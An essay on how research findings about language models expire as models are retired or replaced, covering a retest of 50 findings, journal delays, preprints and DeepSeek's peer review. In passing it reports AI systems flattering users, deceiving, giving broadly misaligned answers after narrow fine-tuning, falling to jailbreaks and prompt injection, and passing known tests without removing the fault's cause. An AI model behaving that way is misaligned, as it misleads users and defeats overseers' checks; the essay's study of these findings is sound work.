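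Some conferences limit what referees can demand. The Association for Computational Linguistics treats papers that appeared less than three months before a submission deadline as contemporaneous, and doesn't require authors to run new experiments to compare their work with them. NeurIPS had a similar rule in 2025, with a cut-off of 1 March for a deadline in mid-May. These rules were written for competing papers, so they don't clearly cover a new version of ChatGPT. But it is unfair to judge a study by something its authors had no time to consider, and that reasoning also applies to new models.

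ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for several ACL conferences, told reviewers in 2025 that asking for a comparison with a "closed" model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, is a common form of lazy reviewing. It said reviewers should ask for one only if it bears directly on the paper's claims. It also warned that closed models can change without notice and may have been trained on the test questions.

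That test seems right for journals too. A referee could ask for results from GPT-5.2 in a paper about what chatbots can do today, but not in a paper about what GPT-4o did in 2024. Authors in the first case could instead narrow their claim, which would take less work.

### When the original model is gone

If a developer retires a model during review, the authors can't run even one extra control that a referee asks for. They can leave the control out or repeat the whole study on another model. Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet for only sixteen months, so it would have been retired by publication in the invented seventeen-month example.

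*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* measured how often the models used in papers are later retired. The study used a GPT-4o-based program to search 61,077 PubMed abstracts for papers that applied a specific language model to a biomedical task, then looked up retirement dates for the 50 models mentioned most often. Those models had 8,931 mentions across 5,242 papers, with a paper that used three of them counting as three mentions.

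In 41.6% of the mentions, the model had already been retired at publication or was due to be retired within two years. Only 256 mentions (2.9%) were of models already retired at publication, but the share was much higher for some models. A third of the 172 papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after its retirement, as did 43 of the 101 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The study treats open-weight models as never retiring. They made up 12.2% of the mentions, which count towards the total but not towards the 41.6%. Another 10.1% were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no published retirement schedule. Of the 6,936 mentions of commercial models with versions, nearly 54% fell within the two-year limit. Counting open-weight models as permanent is fair in principle, but a hospital without the hardware to run a large model depends on a company that could stop hosting it.

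The 41.6% is also likely to rise. The study lists GPT-4o, with 1,318 mentions, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI now plans to retire the last listed snapshots in January 2027. If all of those papers fell within the two-year limit, the share would reach 56%. The true figure would be somewhat lower because some of the papers came out before January 2025.

However, the study counts Claude 3 Opus as retired, although researchers can still apply to use it. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its other retired models won't help outsiders check results unless the company also lets them run those models.

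Parts of a paper can still be checked after the model it studied is retired. If the researchers saved the model's answers, others can grade them again and redo the statistics, but they can't find out whether a differently worded question would have produced a different answer. Betley and colleagues published their training data and code, and used open-weight Qwen models for part of the study. Outsiders can keep repeating that part, but they can repeat the GPT-4o part only while OpenAI lets people fine-tune that model.

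## Does a finding still hold once the model has been replaced?

Researchers can check whether a finding still holds by repeating the old test on newer models. Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University did this for 50 widely cited findings about language models and posted the results online on 2 November 2026. They used 20 models, large and small, that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 22 of the 50 effects had largely disappeared.

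| Verdict in September 2026 | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Social biases, vulnerability to jailbreaks, made-up names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models favouring their own work, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

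### The one-fifth threshold

For each finding, Queen and Zou calculated a relative effect size, *e*:

**e = size of the effect in newer models ÷ size of the effect in the original paper**

An *e* of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was in the paper, and 0 means it has gone. A finding counts as expired when *e* is 0.2 or less, meaning at most a fifth of the effect remains.

For example, in 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and tried to find every work it cited. Fifty-five percent of the citations were fake. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding counts as expired if newer models invent 11% of their citations or fewer. If they invented 22%, *e* would be 0.4 and the finding would not have expired. Queen and Zou sent the original prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a citation,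 though some other models still did.

A single threshold makes 50 very different findings comparable, but it ignores how much harm the remaining effect can do. A model that invents 11% of its citations puts about three fake ones in a list of 30, so nobody could rely on the list without checking it. The problem is worse for dangerous behaviour. The GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of their selected questions. By the same rule, that finding would expire at 4%, but few companies would want to sell a chatbot that praised Nazis or suggested a hitman in one answer in 25.

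### What disappeared and what stayed

The expired findings are mostly about tasks that models once couldn't do. Newer models can count the letters in a word, do arithmetic in bases other than ten and find a fact in the middle of a very long document. Some faults of other kinds have also faded. Models leak private details far less often than they did when summarising meetings, and they no longer fail to answer much more often in Arabic than in English. One paper reported that models preferred abstracts written by AI, but the trend in newer models now points the other way.

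Several of the weakened findings concern problems that may be more fundamental to how language models work. One is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't work out that B is A. Another is that models struggle with questions that require combining two facts. Models have also become less vulnerable, though not immune, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text the model will read).

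The findings that lasted are mostly about preferences and judgement. Researchers and companies often use one model to grade the answers of others, and models in this role favour their own answers more strongly than they did in the original paper. These findings probably lasted because developers often have no answer key for whether an essay deserves a 7 or an 8, whereas they can easily detect and correct a wrong letter count. The third strengthened finding doesn't fit this explanation. Models asked for random numbers choose some much more often than others, which is very easy to measure. Perhaps few developers have tried to fix it.

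Queen and Zou also sorted the findings by subject. Five of the nine on reasoning had expired, as had six of the 11 on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. Among the other 30 findings, 11 had expired. The groups are too small to show whether sycophancy and deception are easier to fix than most problems. A different verdict on just one of the 11 findings in that group would have changed its expired share by nine percentage points.

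### How long the findings lasted

Queen and Zou also estimated when each expired finding crossed the one-fifth line. This took about 16 months on average, according to Губайловский's article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The original papers appeared between late 2022 and late 2025. The shortest-lived effect he mentions, reasoning for too long about simple arithmetic, was gone after a month and a half. A tendency to describe Black women in stereotyped terms as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

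Sixteen months is not long compared with the time journals take. If an effect starts to fade when the authors post a preprint, and the paper then spends Nature's median of 321 days in review, about two-thirds of the sixteen months has passed by the time the journal accepts the paper.

But the average covers only findings that have expired. The other 28 would raise it if they ever expired. A chart in the TechInsider article shows about 60% of the effects still noticeable in new models two years after publication. Stephen Turner therefore overstated the result when he wrote, in a blog post about Queen and Zou, that most of the claims stop being true within a few months. Most had expired *or weakened* within 15 months, but fewer than half had expired at all.

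### Is 44% a fair estimate?

Queen and Zou's 50 findings are widely cited ones rather than a random sample, so developers are more likely to know about them and work on them. A fault that only a few specialists have read about may last much longer. Widely cited findings may also have exaggerated effects, since striking results attract citations and some are partly luck. Repeating the test would then give a smaller effect even if the models hadn't improved. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should catch the worst cases. So 44% may be too high for the literature as a whole, and I would be surprised if it were much too low.

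The verdicts also come from trend lines. Queen and Zou plotted the size of each effect against the models' release dates, fitted a line, and read off its value at 30 September 2026. This uses all 20 models and prevents one odd result from deciding the verdict, but it can hide a model in which the effect is still strong, as they acknowledge. Suppose that seven of the eight newest models invent 2% of their citations and the eighth invents 40%. These figures are made up, and a simple average stands in for the trend line:

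**(7 × 2% + 40%) ÷ 8 = 6.75%, so e = 6.75 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.12**

The finding has expired by a wide margin, but people who use the eighth model still face nearly three-quarters of the original problem. Conversely, a few weak models can keep a finding current after the best models have overcome the fault. For a reader interested in one product, the relevant result is the one for that model, not the overall verdict.

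A trend line can also give the wrong date for when an effect disappeared. If an effect stays the same for a year and then vanishes because developers adopt a new training method, a smooth line will show a gradual decline and may put the end months too early or too late. The estimates of how long findings last are therefore less certain than the observation that many effects are now small.

### Four kinds of claim

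Iacono suggests that readers ask which part of a conclusion depends on the tested model being close to the current one. He sorts claims into four kinds and says how easily he expects each to go out of date. He presents this as an unvalidated proposal. Queen and Zou's results offer a rough check, but they used their own categories, so matching their findings to Iacono's four kinds involves some guesswork.

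| Kind of claim | Iacono's examples | How easily he expects it to change | Queen and Zou's closest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, "AI can't do X" | Easily, after a major new model | Most capability failures they list had expired |
| Behaviour of a deployed product | Refusals, use of tools, speed, cost | Easily, when the product or its rules change | Extra non-answers in Arabic had expired; jailbreaks had only weakened |
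| Error patterns and mechanisms | Types of failure, effects of wording, models as judges | Varies | Trouble with long documents had expired; the reversal curse had weakened; self-preference had grown |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, changes at work | Often slowly | No close match |

The first row agrees well with the experiments, and Iacono's own examples are consistent with both. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though the two scores came from different set-ups.

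The third row also fits, but "varies" would have fitted almost any result. Knowing in advance which error patterns will last would be more useful. Queen and Zou's results suggest that this may depend on whether a developer could easily score the error and train against it, but this is a guess made after seeing the results.

The fourth row matters most for research with human participants. Queen and Zou's results can't confirm it, because sending prompts to models doesn't show whether people trust, learn from or misuse a newer chatbot in the same way as an older one. Iacono warns that even findings about people depend on the model, because it is part of what the participants experienced.

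In *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026) asks why anyone should care whether an obsolete version of GPT beats an obsolete version of Gemini. He thinks it is worth looking for behaviour that all the tested models share, because it may be a general feature of language models. He is right that a ranking of old models has little value. But models of the same period also share training methods, so a fault common to all of them can later disappear from all of them. Even strong models used to miscount letters, for example, but that finding no longer holds.

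### What a better-behaved model disproves

AI safety papers often describe unwanted behaviour, such as lying or ignoring instructions. Good behaviour from a newer model on the same test can refute the old finding, depending on what the authors claimed, but people tend to assume that it does.

A newer model can't refute a finding that something can happen. If GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after narrow training in 2025, then a language model can do so, whatever GPT-6 does. Only a mistake in the original experiment, such as bad grading, would overturn the claim. If a newer model behaves well, that shows the problem is avoidable.

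The claim that it can happen *in the newer model* is different, and a clean result counts against that one. How much it counts depends on the number of trials. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a handy approximation for the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

After 300 trials without a failure, the model could still fail 1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million such trials, and they would have to resemble the model's actual use.

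Testing a newer model can quite easily refute a claim that something happens often, at least for that model, because most tests measure frequency. The questions and settings have to match the original test, since the way a researcher asks can change the result, as the later dialect studies found.

But how often a model does something is different from how often it happens in the world. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 referred to works that don't exist. This is consistent with Queen and Zou's verdict that the citation finding has expired, because their verdict is for September 2026 and many authors in 2025 were presumably using older or cheaper models than the best available. Still, if models invent a tenth as many citations per reference list and people ask them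 for ten times as many lists, just as many fake citations enter the scientific literature as before.

**"This gets worse with scale."** One well-behaved new model is little evidence against this claim, even if the model is very large, because its developer has probably changed the training as well. Suppose that small models from 2024 deceive users in 10% of tests and large ones in 20%, while the small and large models of 2026 do so in 2% and 4% (these figures are also invented). The effect has fallen to a fifth of its former size, so it would count as expired, but large models are still twice as deceptive as small ones. Testing a claim about size requires comparing small and large models that developers trained in the same way, rather than tracking results by release date. Making that comparison was also the hard part of the argument over Zhou's Nature paper and o1.

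When a finding is a claim about mechanism, a newer model's good behaviour may even agree with it. For example, if a new student model picked up nothing from an old, unmatched teacher in the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, that result would be consistent with the mechanism they proposed. To refute a mechanism, researchers have to recreate the supposed cause in a new model and show that the effect doesn't follow.

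A regulator deciding whether developers should test for a type of behaviour at all can rely on an old demonstration that it is possible. To decide whether today's chatbots are safe for children, the regulator needs to know how often the behaviour happens now.

### Fixing the symptom but not the cause

A published test shows developers what to fix. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". Users benefit when the fix is thorough, but a later retest is hard to interpret because a developer can train a model to pass the known test without removing the cause of the failure.

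Sycophancy is a good example. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because users complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, including harmful ones. According to Губайловский, the company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate approval in training. A model rewarded for approval might learn to flatter users, give in when they disagree, or shift its opinions to match theirs.

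Queen and Zou found that two such habits changed in opposite directions. Models now rarely abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, but their praise follows the user's preferences more than it used to. We would expect roughly this pattern if developers had trained away the most famous symptom of sycophancy and left its cause in place, though the two habits may have different causes. The second result is still a good reason not to conclude from the first that sycophancy has been solved.

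Sending the original prompts to new models, as Queen and Zou did with the citation study, is the fairest way to compare a new result with an old one. It is also the test a developer could most easily have trained for, either deliberately or because the prompts were already online when it collected training data. A model that has only memorised the number of *r*s in "strawberry" will pass the old test and fail on other words. A convincing retest therefore needs both the original questions, for comparison, and new ones of the same kind, to check that the improvement is general.

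A claim that seems to have expired can also be retested under harder conditions, such as repeated pressure from the user. Researchers at the University of Arizona had seven models hold long conversations in which the user kept insisting on something false. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) appears to describe the same study. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same statement, a weakness that tests with a single question can miss. The newest of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, so the study can't show whether current models give in to repeated pressure.

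A student who gets a list of real references doesn't need to know why the fake ones disappeared. The cause matters much more in safety research, because the worry there is usually about how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

### The hard case: health advice from old chatbots

The Oxford study of health advice is hard to classify because it tested models and people together. The researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them what condition might be involved and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any source they liked.

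| | Models alone | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question.

Kevin Roose objected that the three models in the study were old. Supporters of the study can reply that most of the failure came from how people used the models. The table supports Roose's objection in one row and the supporters' reply in another.

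The models alone identified conditions 94.9% of the time, so a flawless new model could add only about 5 points, while about 60 points were lost when people used the models. A higher score on medical questions can't close that gap. Roose's objection is much stronger for choosing what to do, where the models alone were right only a little more than half the time and a better model could gain almost 44 points. But ChatGPT Health, a newer product, still underestimated the urgency of about half the emergencies in the triage study. That was a different test, so we can't compare the percentages, but it gives no reason to think the problem had gone away.

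The reply about users also has a weakness, because how people use a chatbot depends partly on the chatbot. If somebody with a headache doesn't mention a stiff neck, a newer model might ask about it. It might also give one clear recommendation where an older model would list several possibilities. Either change could help people a great deal without raising the model's own score. The 60-point gap could therefore shrink with a better-designed product. It could also stay the same, since people may ignore the question or misunderstand the advice.

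Age is a bigger problem for another study that Axios mentions. A team led by a Brown University researcher concluded that chatbots may break ethical rules when people use them as therapists. The team prompted models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Its finding is about how those models respond, which developers can change with the next release.

A retest of the Oxford study would need new participants, so it can't use Queen and Zou's quicker method. The Oxford team also tried simulating patients with a computer program, but the simulated conversations didn't predict the failures they saw with real people. The most informative design would randomly assign some participants to a current model and others to GPT-4o, using the original scenarios. If the current model's users did better than GPT-4o's, the improvement would come from the model. If both groups did better than the original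 participants, people had probably become more skilled at using chatbots. If neither group did better than the original participants, the finding would still hold for the current model.

Researchers don't have much time left to use GPT-4o as the older model, because OpenAI plans to retire its last snapshots in January 2027. After that, researchers could still use Llama 3.

Until someone runs such a trial, the experiment supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. Ordinary people often didn't get the right answer from chatbots that could produce it on their own, so a model's score on medical questions is poor evidence that it will help the public. This limit of the test applies to GPT-5.2 as much as to GPT-4o, though the gap between what a model can answer and what people learn from it may well be different now.

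### Claims about "AI" in general

The findings in many papers go out of date sooner than necessary because researchers state them too broadly. In one 2026 audit, 52.5% of abstracts contained claims about "AI" or "language models" as a whole. A new release can make such a claim false even though every number in the paper remains correct.

A little arithmetic shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that each new model has a 10% chance of lacking the fault that a paper describes, and that the models are independent of each other. The chance that *all* of the next ten models have the fault is:

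**0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%**

Developers copy each other's methods, so many models may lose a fault at about the same time. Authors who write that language models flatter their users rarely mean every model, but they seldom say how many exceptions they would accept. This makes it hard to decide when the claim has stopped being true.

In his post on Queen and Zou, Turner gives an example from PLOS One. *Designing life science assessments in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, published in April 2026, concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All of the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, which was 23 months old by then. Turner thought the study was well designed and noted that its authors acknowledged this limitation in their discussion. The journal had received the paper only in December 2025, so review and production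 took about four of the 23 months. Faster review would have made very little difference to the claim, but it would have stayed true if it had been limited to GPT-4o instead of covering generative AI in general.

University press offices can make the problem worse. The headline of Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* presents the Arizona experiment as a finding about generative AI in general, though the text lists the seven models tested and names GPT-3.5 as the most vulnerable. According to Hedrih, the best model affirmed the false statement in 0.08% of responses and the worst in 12.3%, a roughly 150-fold difference. The headline was therefore too broad even for the models the researchers had tested, before anyone released a new one.

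The same caution applies to Queen and Zou. "Almost half of findings about language models have expired" is itself a claim about a whole class of models, based on 50 findings and 20 models. They dated their verdicts 30 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later.

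## Are general-science journals a good place for AI safety evidence?

Queen and Zou published their verdicts on a web page without waiting for a journal. Stephen Turner wrote in a blog post about them that months of peer review would probably have made the findings out of date. He advises other researchers to post a preprint first, or perhaps to skip peer review if their results will be out of date before the first requests for revisions arrive.

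The physician Vinay Prasad (2026) is harsher in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*. He criticizes the Nature Medicine comparison of general chatbots with two AI tools for doctors. The researchers updated the models during review and ran their last tests in February 2026, but the paper came out in June, so Prasad calls it "already obsolete". He blames the whole process of writing, reviewing, editing and typesetting, and considers the result useless by the time it appears.

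Prasad was writing about medicine, but the same argument is easy to make about AI safety. It has four premises:

- Governments and companies make safety decisions within months.
- Journal review delays the evidence.
- The delay takes away much of the evidence's value.
- Faster outlets check the evidence well enough.

If all four claims are true, researchers should publish safety evidence somewhere else. Each is partly true, but the last two are not supported well enough to justify that conclusion.

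### Decisions that take weeks and decisions that take years

Some safety decisions take only weeks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The US government was worried about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and asked the company to restrict access. According to Iacono's chronology, Anthropic had restored access by 1 July, 22 days after the launch. A journal that received a paper on launch day would probably still have been looking for referees. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

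Companies make similar decisions with incomplete evidence. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because of the models' knowledge of biological and other weapons. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the companies could neither prove nor rule out that their models posed weapons-related risks.

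Other decisions take legislators years, such as whether developers must test their models at all and who is liable when a chatbot causes harm. An old demonstration that a failure is possible can be enough for these decisions, so a paper that takes a year to appear can still be in time.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. A regulator that accepted only journal articles as evidence would nearly always have to wait.

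### What a preprint does about the delay

A public preprint removes much of the delay. Anyone could read about emergent misalignment in February 2025, eleven months before Nature published the finding. If the Nature Medicine team had posted its February results as soon as they were ready, readers could have read them months earlier.

Certification is still delayed, because no referee has vouched for a paper until a journal accepts it. Some experts who advise governments use papers before then. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which 75 experts prepared for governments, said that not all its sources were peer-reviewed because the field was moving so fast. It promised to use only high-quality sources, so the experts did some of the checking themselves.

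AI experts can assess a preprint on its merits, but judges and members of parliament usually can't, so they have more reason to rely on a journal's approval. The delay before a journal approves a paper therefore matters most to non-experts like them.

### Is the evidence useless by the time it appears?

Prasad's only evidence that the medical comparison is obsolete is its dates. He has a point about the products, since the paper tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic had released versions 4.7 and 4.8 by the end of June. But to show that the *result* was obsolete, he would need evidence that newer versions had changed it. A hospital deciding in June whether to pay for a specialised tool was surely better off with a blinded comparison from February than with the seller's claims.

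Prasad also argues that accuracy will be the least important factor in doctors' choice of medical AI, behind speed and access to patients' records. He may be right, but if so, an accuracy study would have been nearly as useless on the day of the test as it was at publication, and publishing it faster wouldn't help.

Delay can make evidence less useful because, by the time it arrives, the finding may no longer be true or someone may have already made the decision it could have informed.

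Queen and Zou's data allow a rough estimate of how often findings stop being true. About 60% of the effects they studied were still noticeable in new models two years after publication. If effects disappear at a steady rate, the share that survives a review of *m* months is:

**0.6^(m/24)**

Assuming a steady rate, about 88% of these findings would still be noticeable after Science's median review of six months, and about 80% after Nature's ten and a half months. The steady rate is a simplification, "noticeable" can mean as little as a fifth of the original effect, and product rankings surely go out of date faster. Still, enough findings would last through even Nature's longer review to be useful.

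The harm can be much greater when evidence arrives too late for a decision. An excellent study of Fable 5's hacking ability published in 2027 could not have helped officials in June 2026. They could only use it to judge whether they had decided well, which might improve the next decision.

### How good is the checking elsewhere?

Turner's suggestion of skipping peer review makes more sense if peer review doesn't achieve much. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, cite research finding that referees often disagree with each other and miss major errors, and that there is little evidence overall that review improves papers. Nature's referees missed the mistake that the model-collapse paper's authors corrected eight months later.

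But the faster outlets have problems too. A preprint goes unchecked unless somebody chooses to examine it. Conferences use referees, but submissions are growing faster than the supply of experienced referees. According to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. The committee overseeing the reviews tripled to 28,000 people, so at least two-thirds hadn't served on it the previous year.

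AI may soon change this comparison. King and Worthington found that AI-written reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the human reviews unusually good. AAAI's 2026 conference added a clearly labelled AI review to the human ones for each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. If journals did the same or went further, they could save much of the time they spend finding referees, which seems to take weeks at Science. Any new experiments would still take months.

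Using AI reviewers for papers on AI safety would also create a conflict of interest. If a journal asked Claude to review a paper about a dangerous fault in Claude, it could hardly call the review independent of the developer. Using several companies' models would help a bit, but all those companies have an interest in how the public sees the risks of AI.

Whether a quick check is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If a blog post wrongly reports that a chatbot flatters its users, other researchers can correct it within a week and little harm is done. But a wrong report that a model *can't* help make a weapon could do serious damage in that week, before it is corrected.

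### What eight referees got from DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made the best-known attempt to put an AI company's own claims through journal review. It released its R1 model and a preprint about it in January 2025 and submitted a manuscript to Nature on 14 February. Nature published the paper on 17 September, 215 days after submission. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025) reports that eight referees, an unusually large number, gave several rounds of feedback.

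Nature's editors welcomed the paper in their editorial *Bring us your LLMs*. They wrote that none of the most widely used language models had previously faced independent peer review in a research journal. They said developers were "marking their own homework", choosing benchmarks that made their models look good and giving too little information about risks. Nature has an obvious interest in persuading companies to submit papers, but the editors could point to specific improvements that peer review had made to this one.

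In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company also toned down passages that described the model as if it were human. In its published replies, it explained how it kept test questions out of the training data and how it evaluates its models' risks.

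Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) calls DeepSeek's study the first peer-reviewed research by a major AI company on the safety risks of its own models. DeepSeek used both standard benchmarks and its own tests. It reported that models with public weights were particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks, a notable admission from a company that gives such models away.

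During the review, DeepSeek also responded to a suspicion, reportedly held by researchers at OpenAI, that it had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by those models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the reply as convincing as any publication could make it.

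Referees could get these answers because DeepSeek wanted its paper in Nature. They have no such leverage over a company that never submits one, and even DeepSeek still hasn't published its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* notes that the 83 pages of supplementary material include a detailed count of mathematics problems and code, but not the data's source or whether the company had the right to use it. It considers the safety evaluation very thorough, but objects that all the tests were fixed, while real attackers keep inventing new tricks.

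Peer review also left scientific questions unsettled. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the referees, praised DeepSeek because it "basically showed its hand". But in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, he doubts that the text R1 writes while "thinking" shows how it reaches its answers. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers, so any dead ends along the way earned the same reward as the useful steps. This matters for safety because a user who takes the text for a true account of the model's reasoning may trust the answers too much.

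The review came too late for most of R1's early users. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by the day the paper appeared, and a company can't recall weights that are already on other people's computers. The preprint and public weights had also let researchers begin testing the central claim months earlier. Lewis Tunstall, another referee, said other laboratories' replication attempts suggested that DeepSeek's training recipe worked without copying OpenAI. The referees mainly helped by obtaining information that nobody outside the company could have found by running the model.

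Nature published the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies with the paper, so readers can judge the exchange. DeepSeek could have kept it private, because Nature (2025) made publication of referees' reports automatic only for papers submitted from 16 June that year, four months after DeepSeek submitted its own. This public record of what referees asked and how a company answered will remain useful long after R1 is obsolete.

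### If only the newest model counts

Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are internal to the companies. She thinks this has made the industry reckless and put the people who study it, regulate it or seek compensation from it at a great disadvantage.

Her description is a little too strong. METR has published an independent assessment of Anthropic, and the US government assessed GPT-5.6 before its public release. But the public can't examine all of these checks. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most capable models, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

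Powles's argument mainly supports studies by outside researchers, though Axios presents it as a reason for peer-reviewed studies. The R1 paper passed peer review, but DeepSeek's own employees ran the tests and wrote the paper. A preprint by university researchers with no ties to the company would better address the problem she describes, even without peer review.

The accountability argument is strongest against people who dismiss every study of an old model. GPT-6.1 Sol was OpenAI's newest Sol model for 49 days. The fast-tracked triage study of ChatGPT Health took 47 days, so an equally fast study of GPT-6.1 Sol would have been current for two days. If findings stopped counting once a newer model came out, hardly any outside finding would count, and only the developer could test a model early enough to say anything about it.

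Supporters of the rule can reply that a regulator has to decide about the model people are using now. If the developer has fixed a fault, restricting the new model because the old one had it would be a mistake. That is a good reply, and it means an old study usually isn't enough to decide what should happen to a new product.

An old study can still shift the burden of proof to the developer. If outsiders show that one model gives dangerous advice and the developer says its successor doesn't, the developer should be able to demonstrate the improvement. It has the new model and, if the researchers published their prompts, the test as well. Running an automated benchmark would cost it very little. Somebody outside the company should run the test or at least check the answers, so that the company isn't again the only judge of its own model.

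### Other places to publish

Each of the other routes gives up some speed, independence or checking.

| Route | Speed | Independence from the developer | Checking before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | Often out with the model | None | Whatever the company chooses |
| Preprint | Days after writing | Depends on the authors | None required |
| Outside evaluator's report | No fixed schedule | Good, but may need the company's cooperation | Mostly the evaluator's own |
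| Rolling review | About a month is the target at one machine-learning journal | Depends on the authors | Referees |
| Conference | About four months at NeurIPS, plus the wait for a deadline | Depends on the authors | Referees, many of them early in their careers |
| Science or Nature | Typically eight to twelve months | Depends on the authors | Editors and referees |
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with updates | Good, though companies comment on drafts | Experts from many countries |

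Developers' reports are the fastest route on the list, since they can cover a model before anyone outside the company has used it, but they are also the easiest to slant. Sun complained to the South China Morning Post about companies publishing "system cards", the documents that describe a new model, with few details.

Outside evaluators can sometimes study things that no academic could. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises METR's November assessment, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed this to Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research. Outsiders would probably struggle to establish that from published models alone. But an evaluator who needs a company's cooperation has a reason to stay on good terms with it, a pressure that journal referees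 mostly don't face.

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research instead of presenting new experiments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its expert panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. For the full 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. Senior advisers, the expert panel, and representatives of industry and civil society then reviewed a combined draft. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

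The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. In the report's first "Key Update", Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes possible within months, sometimes weeks. In January, models that reason step by step were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, all major developers were training their general-purpose models to reason this way. Between January and August, the time horizon of the best systems on software tasks grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours.

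The first update to the International AI Safety Report, published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered managing those risks, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The full second edition came out in February 2026. The first update lists the panel and the senior advisers among its contributors, but not the industry and civil-society reviewers named in the full edition. If those groups didn't review it, the authors worked faster partly because they consulted fewer people.

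Even this schedule couldn't keep up with every release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI released new frontier models within minutes of each other on 5 February, the same month as the second edition. A report that summarises hundreds of studies is still useful after two new models come out, and the next update can cover them, whereas a journal article has no schedule for updates.

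### A preprint for now, a journal for later

Iacono suggests publishing in two stages, because he thinks it is a mistake to treat preprints and journals as competitors. Researchers would first release a dated preprint with their code and data, which others could check and the researchers could update. A journal would then review the claims that should last, and look more closely at the study's design, ethics and consequences.

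Betley and colleagues released their work as a preprint, then as a conference paper, and then in Nature. DeepSeek's Nature paper also began as a preprint. The journal accepted both papers even though their main results were already well known, so posting early needn't keep a paper out of a famous journal.

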